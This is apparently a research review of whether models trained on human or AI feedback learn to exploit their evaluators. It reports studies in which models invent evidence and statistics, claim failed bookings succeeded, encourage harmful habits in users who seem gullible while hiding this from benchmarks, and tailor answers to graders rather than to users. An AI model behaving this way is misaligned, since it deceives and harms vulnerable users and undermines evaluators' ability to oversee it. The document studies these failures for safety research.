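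In the passage task, both models invented evidence. Evaluators often found the starting model's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently. For a question about open-access journals, it made up statistics about the economic benefits, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

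### Training on correct answers

Training can make a model's mistakes harder to catch even when it doesn't reward the model for approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, often solved the problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. This was not exploitation of evaluators' limits, because the reward did not depend on any evaluator's opinion.

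Wen and colleagues ran the control that can help rule this out, in which they trained more models on true correctness. People judged these models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

This control works better for the programs than for the passages. The program itself earns the reward, so training on all the tests shapes the whole program, and evaluators became better calibrated as well as more confident. In the passage task, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so nothing encouraged it to argue well. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which did not count as approval. Still, the comparison shows that the arguments became persuasive only when they affected the reward.

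These results don't show whether the models represented their wrong answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to find out with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats this kind of result as the probe failing to transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether the model has some other internal signal of its errors.

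### What the models and the reward could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, written for the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had planned to build on the study's published code, but noticed that the models they trained with it gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

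This happened because, as the code shows, both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

The policy received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut the text from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to identify the correct answer, and it rated about 86–88% of them as insufficient. GPT-4o could answer at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so it was a reasonable, though imperfect, judge.

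On most questions, then, the policy could only guess, and the reward model could not distinguish correct guesses from incorrect ones. The policy could increase its reward mainly by making its arguments more plausible.

This is hard to discover from the original paper. An appendix omits the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, and the policy did see part of it, so the omission doesn't show that the reward model never saw the passage.

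### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings, the passage task with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, they reproduced the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering.

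Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, though the training curve in their appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%. In the original study, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared.

This is good evidence that the missing text had kept the original model from learning to answer correctly. It is less clear that the missing text caused the reward hacking. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. Either the newer model or the new instructions must therefore have been enough to remove it. In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

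Besides changing the order of reasoning and answering, the new instructions describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and tell the reward model not to trust the unverified ones. Invented quotations were one of the original model's main ways of persuading people, so a reward model that can recognize them is harder to exploit.

Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking more narrowly than exploitation, which can continue while a model becomes more accurate. They did not repeat the human study, and only human verdicts on the corrected model could show whether its remaining mistakes had become more persuasive. They argue that a model must learn to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people in this way. That is a reasonable expectation, since the policy never trained against the evaluators themselves, but accuracy and reward alone cannot confirm it.

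The critics found smaller problems in the programming task. The code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The critics did not re-run this task with the problems fixed. In a forum version of their critique, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect in the programming task.

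### How the original team replied

In a reply included in the forum version, members of the original team said they had deliberately used flawed reward models to study what happens when supervision is flawed. They said they had not instructed the models to deceive, fine-tuned them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also argued that the reward models' flaws differed enough from human evaluators' weaknesses that the effect on people could fairly be called unintended.

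They also defended the set-up as realistic. They said that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long document.

The last argument has some force. With three minutes and the full passage, the human evaluators were right about the starting model's answers only 57% to 59% of the time, so they were not much better informed than someone who had never seen the passage. But they did have some information, and a reward model trained on their verdicts could have learned from that information only if it had also seen the passage. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier research the team cited had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

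Whether the flaws were intended affects how far the result applies to other models, but not whether the policy exploited them.

### What the criticism changes

The criticism barely weakens the case against random error. It concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models, but the evaluators had the full passages and judged both models under the same conditions. They approved the trained model's wrong answers more often than the starting model's wrong answers to the same questions.

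The result is easier to explain because the reward model did not see the passage. Its Youden's index was about zero without it, so accuracy should have shown no trend, and it showed roughly none. Training could still favour some arguments over others. The passage task therefore resembles an experiment with planted errors, except that the people who judged the final answers had information that the reward model lacked, and the persuasive features still worked on them.

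The criticism is much stronger against the claim that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Wen and colleagues presented their method as standard practice, but a developer who wanted correct answers about a document would normally show the document to both the policy and the reward model. Two of the three results come from the task without the document. In the only setting that anyone has re-run, accuracy rose instead of staying flat once the setup was corrected. The increases of 24.1 and 23.5 points in the task without the document are therefore poor estimates of the effect elsewhere.

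The programming result is more convincing. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and developers do reward programs for passing limited sets of tests. However, Wen and colleagues chose the two simplest tests because their own evaluators tested programs in a similar way. The control with all the tests suggests that a developer with a fuller test suite would see a smaller effect.

The passage task may still resemble some real training. An evaluator who cannot check the results might ask a model about research that it cannot do properly. In their work on planted flaws, Lyu and colleagues similarly found exploitation only on questions that their model usually got wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in production systems trained on feedback from users. They question how strong the effect is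 when developers train on the judgments of paid annotators.

### Has anyone repeated the human study?

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with human raters, with or without the corrections. A useful repeat would show the full passage to the policy and the reward model, and keep both the blind comparison and the control trained on correct answers. Several later studies with people have some of these features.

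*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closest, training two versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants. One learned from ratings given right after a conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A larger language model supplied all the training ratings.

Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether the product met the requirement.

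| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two assistants about equally, although the one trained on immediate ratings led them to much worse purchases. Random errors in those first ratings would not explain why that training produced the worse assistant. But the participants never used the assistant from before training, so we can't tell from their ratings whether training on immediate ratings made one assistant more misleading or training on outcomes made the other more honest. Liang and colleagues did track the change over time in experiments with simulated shoppers, and found that satisfaction rose while the value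 of the decisions fell.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave more top ratings, and the models used more misleading language. On political questions, for example, vague qualifying phrases increased by 9.8%. The paper measured how often such language appeared, so it does not show how many people would have believed it.

Research on persuasion is mixed on whether optimization makes text more convincing to people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. Using it to choose among a model's possible replies could make conversations substantially more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested 835 people and found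 that fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on political attitudes, but further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing.

Both studies measured how people's opinions changed on political issues, many of which have no correct answer, so neither gives a false positive rate. The developers also set out to make these models persuasive, whereas the concern about RLHF is that it may make models more persuasive when developers are aiming for something else.

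A recent experiment without human raters produced behavior closer to the invented evidence in the passage task. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to argue for the prosecution in historical criminal trials, rewarding them for convincing a simulated juror. Over 100 training steps against a juror who was hard to persuade, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. When asked whether such claims were true, later versions of the models were worse than earlier ones at recognizing the same inventions.

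## Do more attention and second opinions remove the mistakes?

When raters approve too many wrong answers, a developer can give them more time or add more raters. Both remedies usually reduce errors, whether the raters were careless or the model was exploiting their limits. To find out which was the cause, the developer has to check whether the remedy works as well on the trained model's wrong answers as on the starting model's.

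### Crossing time with training

Suppose raters accept 45% of a trained model's wrong answers when they have one minute and only 5% when they have ten. The raters may have been careless when they had one minute, or the model may have learned a style that only persuades people in a hurry. Extra time would reduce the mistakes in either case, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is right.

A more informative experiment varies both which model wrote the wrong answers and how much time raters have. The table gives invented acceptance rates for three cases. As in an earlier example, 10% of the starting model's wrong answers are polished and 70% of the trained model's are.

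| Wrong answers accepted | Starting model, 1 minute | Trained model, 1 minute | Starting model, 10 minutes | Trained model, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 15% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Exploitation of hurried raters | 15% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Exploitation of flaws that time does not reveal | 15% | 45% | 10% | 40% |

With random slips, raters treat plain and polished answers alike. When the model exploits their hurry, raters given one minute accept 10% of plain wrong answers and 60% of polished ones, but raters given ten minutes accept 5% of each. When the polished answers contain mistakes that raters don't know enough to spot, the extra time only lowers acceptance of these answers from 60% to 55%.

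The full experiment, which varies both the model and the rating time, can distinguish exploitation of hurried raters from random slips. When the trained model exploits hurry, extra time lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 40 points for that model and 10 for the starting model. With 100 wrong answers in each cell, chance moves that 30-point difference by only about seven points. Testing only the trained model would also show the greatest benefit from extra time in this case, but comparing both models only at ten minutes could not distinguish it from random slips.

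The researcher should assign the time limits at random. Raters who set their own pace may spend longest on the answers they find hardest, which can make extra time look useless.

### Does extra time help in practice?

The best-known comparisons of models before and after training cover only half of this design, because Wen and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues gave people a single time limit for each task. Nobody knows whether the trained models' wrong answers would have kept their advantage if raters had had an hour.

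Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write wrong solutions that a small verifier would accept. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones had subtler flaws, and people given 45 seconds judged them less accurately. The human result comes from a pilot with design flaws, but it suggests that training against a weak automatic checker can also produce mistakes that hurried people miss.

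*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time people had but did not compare models. People with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people who had to hurry. Among those with enough time, however, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without one. The difference was modest, but it suggests that extra time helps less if raters spend it consulting a model.

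Attention also helps more with some kinds of mistake than with others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. When catching an error required understanding the rules for which figures counted, they caught only 31%, although those rules appeared on every screen.

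A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was too small or because participants were already doing their best. Time spent on the whole task had almost no correlation with accuracy. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, slower participants did somewhat better, but they also rejected more correct figures. Because participants chose their own pace, neither result shows what a longer time limit would have done.

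The uneven detection rates meet the condition in the third row of the table, because a model rewarded by these people would lose less reward for misapplying a rule than for swapping digits. But nobody trained a model on their verdicts, so the experiment shows only that a model could exploit their limits.

Raters also adjust their effort to what they expect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed drafts and could look up figures to check them. When the instructions gave the share of faulty drafts as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions gave the true share, it looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through, a difference due entirely to the amount of checking.

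A trained model could have a similar effect on people if its answers looked so reliable that raters stopped checking them. The answers would have caused those lapses, so the lapses would not be random. Researchers should therefore record how much raters check as well as how much time they have, as Wen and colleagues did for programs.

### Inconsistent, tired and stressed raters

Some rater error is unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PRISM, a data set of chatbot answer ratings, about 20% of the pairs of ratings they compared differed by at least 15 points.

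Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings do not reflect a preference, because people answer questions even when they have no settled view. They also argue that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, which also occurred among raters who passed attention checks.

Their second data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a model are. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

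If certain wordings reliably lower harm ratings, the error is systematic, and a policy might learn to use similar wording in its answers. But no one in PluriHarms rated exactly the same request twice, so these differences could also come from the kind of instability that produced the three scores for "Hello". It would be better to test whether many raters' scores shift in the same direction when the wording changes.

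Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They take this as evidence against ordinary noise, which they expect to be symmetric. But careless answers can also lower the average when the scale has a ceiling. Suppose a careful rater gives dangerous requests an average score of 90. A rater who scores 30% of them at random, averaging 50 on those, and scores the rest carefully will average 78 overall. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that raters share a bias.

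Evidence on fatigue is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels lengthened from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 labels, and two of the three people increasingly gave the same label five or more times in a row. Agreement among the three fell most steeply in the batches where this repetition increased.

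*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no sign of fatigue among people who picked the more human-seeming of two documents. They chose the control group's document 45.9% of the time early in a session and 46.0% late in it.

A tired rater who repeats the last label makes mistakes that depend on the order of the answers, which a policy does not control. These mistakes should affect the starting and trained models equally if the researcher shuffles their answers together. A policy could exploit fatigue if tired raters relied more on tone or length.

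Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained stress may prefer different answers, perhaps ones with intense emotional validation. These effects mostly average out if stress varies independently around a normal state, but if most raters are stressed for months, collecting more ratings doesn't remove them.

Suppose rested raters prefer a blunt correct answer to a soothing wrong one 70% of the time, and strained raters only 40% of the time. If a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, the correct answer wins 64% of comparisons. If four-fifths do, it wins only 46%, and a reward model will learn to favour the soothing answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data yet.

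### Flaws that need an expert

If raters lack the knowledge to recognize a flaw, a second opinion from someone with the same background may not help. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to people who were venting or asking for advice online. They told the model to act as a close friend or a therapist, or gave it no role. The replies written as a friend more often endorsed the person's account of events or judgement of other people, and less often offered another way of seeing the situation.

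Ninety-four members of the public rated the replies, with about three ratings per reply. They answered a direct question about endorsement, but their majority vote detected only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. The sample is small, and the annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement. An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), found a similar gap. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a response dismissive, at least one crowd rater thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding.

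Raters can miss a flaw without rewarding it. The public gave the friend and therapist replies almost the same average score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. If that difference is due to chance, training on these scores would not make endorsement more common, because endorsing more earns no extra reward. But Chi and colleagues could not rule out a slight preference for the friend replies, and strong optimization can amplify even a slight preference.

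### When users and expert testers disagreed

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a developer has second opinions but gives more weight to the larger group. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, as did the user tests described earlier. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly reported.

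OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had to choose between acting on favourable figures and acting on a vague warning. It released the GPT-4o update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

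The experts had spent considerable time with successive models and knew how OpenAI wanted the models to behave. Adding more test users would not have provided this advantage.

The disagreement alone does not show that the model was exploiting users' approval. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, which users may have liked for good reasons. OpenAI has not published how often users approved flawed answers from the old and new versions. The stronger evidence is that users' clicks were part of the training reward. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

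### What a majority vote can fix

If five raters each accept 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three accept a particular wrong answer is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If five raters each miss 20% of wrong answers, and their misses are independent, a majority vote accepts only about 6% of wrong answers, which cuts errors by more than two-thirds. If all five miss the same 20% and catch the rest, the majority still accepts 20%, as would a majority of five hundred raters who miss those same answers.

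Real raters' mistakes are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared. Suppose five raters share a blind spot that covers a tenth of wrong answers, and each independently accepts 11% of the others. Each rater then accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, but the majority accepts 11%, nearly all of them from the blind spot. Unanimous approval is also much weaker evidence that an answer is right. All five raters would accept 10% of wrong answers, compared with 0.03% for five independent raters who each accept 20%.

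### Nine judges, about two votes

Language-model judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, for instance whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The reference label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli recorded which pairs each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors, which averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

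effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The formula measures how much averaging reduces the variance of the judges' errors, so the result doesn't mean that any two judges could replace the panel. The formula also implies that, with the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

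Having the judges reason step by step, the nearest equivalent to giving people more time, raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Across this and three other data sets, more sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested such methods inside reinforcement learning.

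People seem to share fewer mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set. But the majority's answer was treated as correct, so the comparison can't detect mistakes that most people make, which are the ones that matter most when human approval is the reward.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Ten judgements from small open models were worth about 3.5.

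Some of the overlap may come from faulty reference labels, because accurate judges will all seem to err when the label is wrong. If 5% of labels were wrong and each judge independently made real mistakes 3.5% of the time, the judges would appear about 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.55. There is no evidence that so many labels were wrong. However, language models helped to produce some of this benchmark's labels, and Kohli avoided the benchmark for that reason.

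Adding judges that make different mistakes helped somewhat. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second data set, about safety, adding the small models raised the majority's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%, the highest of any panel they tested there.

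### When shared mistakes show exploitation

Judges who erred at random would rarely all err on the same item, so shared mistakes show that the errors have some structure, but not that a model has learned to exploit it. The judges in Kohli's experiment shared mistakes about sentences from existing data sets, and no policy had trained on their verdicts.

Hossain and colleagues compared errors before and after training, but they trained the judges. The correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, which suggests that this kind of training does not by itself make judges err alike. To detect exploitation, a researcher has to train the policy and keep the judges fixed.

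The same panel should then assess wrong answers from the starting and trained models without knowing which model wrote each one. The invented figures below show how often the rater who supplied the reward would accept a wrong answer, and how often a majority of five that includes this rater would.

| Wrong answers accepted | Starting model, one rater | Starting model, majority | Trained model, one rater | Trained model, majority |
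|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 20% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Exploitation of one rater's quirk | 20% | 6% | 60% | 12% |
| Exploitation of a shared blind spot | 20% | 11% | 56% | 51% |

In the second row, the model has learned to exploit a weakness that only the original rater has. The other four still accept 20% of the trained model's wrong answers, so they outvote the original rater most of the time. In the third row, training has increased the share of wrong answers that fall in the shared blind spot from 10% to 50%, so the vote hardly helps.

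So the mistakes may not have been random even if a majority vote removes most of them. The vote helps most in the second row, where the model is exploiting one rater. The sign of exploitation is that the original rater accepts wrong answers from the trained model more often than from the starting model. The majority vote then shows how widely other raters share the weakness.

The analysis should count answers instead of votes. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses using ten judges. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 questions when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one observation. A researcher who treats votes as independent could mistake a chance difference between the starting and trained models for an effect of training.

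## Do trained models treat different evaluators differently?

If evaluators make only random errors, training gives a policy no incentive to make different kinds of mistake with each of them. A policy that exploits its evaluators does have that incentive if it can tell them apart.

The idealized formula for RLHF shows how a policy could come to treat people differently. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, training reweights the responses to each kind of user separately. In an invented example, users ask a chatbot about a harmful habit. Before training, it encourages the habit in 1% of replies and gives sound advice in the rest. Users approve the two kinds of reply at these rates:

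| Users | Encouragement | Sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable (2% of users) | 80% | 30% |
| Others (98% of users) | 5% | 80% |

If the model can't tell the users apart, it almost stops giving encouragement, because encouragement gets 6.5% approval on average and sound advice gets 79%. If it can tell them apart and β is 10, encouragement rises to 60% of replies to exploitable users and almost disappears for everyone else. Across all users, encouragement rises only from 1% to 1.2% of replies, so a developer who watched the average would notice very little.

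### Exploiting 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this pattern in an experiment with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users gave conversations a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made the approved kind of conversation more likely, and the next round used the updated model. The experiment had four settings:

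| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

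At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. The original model had mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it.

In the booking setting, no user can see the tool fail. People who talk to a therapist differ more from one another, and many would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The exploitable users had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others had backgrounds that implied independence, and they gave more sensible feedback.

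Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to respond appropriately to the rest. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two user profiles that differ only in character traits. The same trained model gave a harmful reply to one and an appropriate reply to the other. The users' problems can't explain the different replies, because they were the same in both profiles.

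That pair is only an illustration, since the users in training differed in many other ways. The model also learned to treat the two groups differently when the profiles did not describe the exploitable users as gullible. Any cue that reliably accompanies exploitable feedback may therefore be enough for the model to distinguish the groups, even without a concept of gullibility.

### Why average scores missed the change

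Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training had been exploitable. When only 2% of users had been exploitable, the therapy model scored no differently from the starting model.

The benchmark questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but here ordinary feedback training produced one. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting.

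To detect such a change, a developer must examine conversations like those used in training and separate the users into groups. In the invented example, a random sample of 300 conversations would contain about three cases of encouragement before training and four afterwards. A sample of 300 conversations with exploitable users would contain about three cases before training and 180 afterwards.

The experiment's main limit is that the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond. As with planted errors, the results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness, but not how common the weakness is. Williams and colleagues reply that, given the 2% result, only a small minority of real users would need to give feedback like this. They ran no trials with real people, which would have been costly and might have been unethical.

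Real cues are probably also less reliable, so only some of the users who seem dependent on the chatbot may be exploitable. With the approval rates in the invented example, encouraging all of these users earns more approval than giving them sound advice only if over 60% of them are exploitable. A small exploitable group could therefore be safe from targeting if its members were hard to identify.

### Real users and matched customers

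Meta has trained a model on feedback from real users but did not test for targeting. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict when users of its chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Meta then used this reward model, together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

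In a live test, users gave the most strongly optimized version 28% more hearts, up from about 0.10% of messages to 0.128%. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the reward model's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation. The optimized model sometimes said goodbye when the user didn't want to leave, and could do so repeatedly if the user's messages were unclear.

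The model seems to have exploited a pattern that holds on average in the feedback by saying goodbye prematurely. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship, but people use the chatbot differently for these purposes, so this doesn't show that the model had learned which users were easiest to please. To test that, Han and colleagues would have had to check whether premature goodbyes increased most among users who rewarded them.

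A more recent study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows how to isolate the effect of a user's vulnerability. It tested 15 models as customer assistants, first finding which of two options each model recommended by default, then telling it to promote the other. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, one customer said that money was extremely tight, and the other said that money was not an issue.

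The researchers counted how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, and calculated

targeting = increase with vulnerable customers − increase with matched customers

Each increase is the difference between replies written with and without the instruction to promote the option. Across nine open models given a plain instruction, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. It was −3.4 points for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so researchers can't assume that models exploit every apparent weakness. Overall, 12 of the 15 models used customers' distress or lack of money to promote the option.

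These models behaved differently because their instructions had changed, not because they had learned to do so from the customers' approval during the study. A deployed assistant that takes advantage of vulnerable people may therefore be following a company's instructions, so its behaviour alone would be weak evidence about its training. Jiang and colleagues' design could test the effect of training by comparing the starting and trained models under the same instructions.

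### When the model cannot see its evaluator

Users reveal a lot about themselves when they talk to a chatbot, but paid raters usually don't, because they judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. Williams and colleagues point out that a model then can't target individual raters' quirks and can exploit only what works on average across all of them. The main exception is when raters talk to the model themselves, because their messages may reveal something about them.

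Suppose half the raters accept 90% of confident wrong answers and the other half accept 10%. Both halves accept 20% of hesitant wrong answers. A model that can't tell the raters apart will average 50% approval for confident wrong answers and 20% for hesitant ones, so training will make it more confident with everyone. It then exploits the first group even though it treats both groups alike, and it loses approval from the second group.

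Evaluators' errors may not be random even if a model treats all evaluators alike. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model didn't know who would judge its answers, but training still made its wrong answers more convincing. When a model can't tell who is evaluating it, the better test is whether evaluators are more likely to accept its wrong answers after training than before.

Targeting requires one policy to change its behaviour according to the evaluator, so a higher error rate under a weaker judge doesn't show it. In the medical and scientific experiments with rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy against a single judge. The policies trained with the weak judge received more undeserved credit, but this is a comparison between separate policies, none of which had a second judge to treat differently.

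Researchers could test this directly by training one policy with two judges and naming the judge in each prompt. Suppose one judge tends to miss invented quotations and the other arithmetic errors. After training, the policy would answer the same questions under each judge's name. If it were exploiting each judge's weakness, it would invent more quotations when the prompt named the first judge and make more arithmetic errors when it named the second.

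Some differences in behaviour are also harmless. A good assistant might explain something more simply to a child than to a specialist, and both might approve. Adapting like this is exploitation only if training makes the model give worse answers to people who are more likely to accept them.

### What models write about graders

A model that can't identify an individual rater may still be able to predict how its work will be scored, for example from the visible tests that often come with programming tasks. Some models write about how they will be scored in their reasoning before they answer, which suggests that they represent the process that scores their output.

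*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI and the AI safety testing organisation Apollo Research, examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are versions saved during training. These checkpoints had been through reinforcement learning for capabilities but not safety training. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, two of them reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number.

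Models from other developers show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic altered the internal activity that represented the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is better evidence than monitoring alone that the representation affected what the model did.

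Written reasoning alone is harder to interpret because it may justify a choice without having caused it. When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model reason before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. The model had been rewarded for users' approval and trained without written reasoning.

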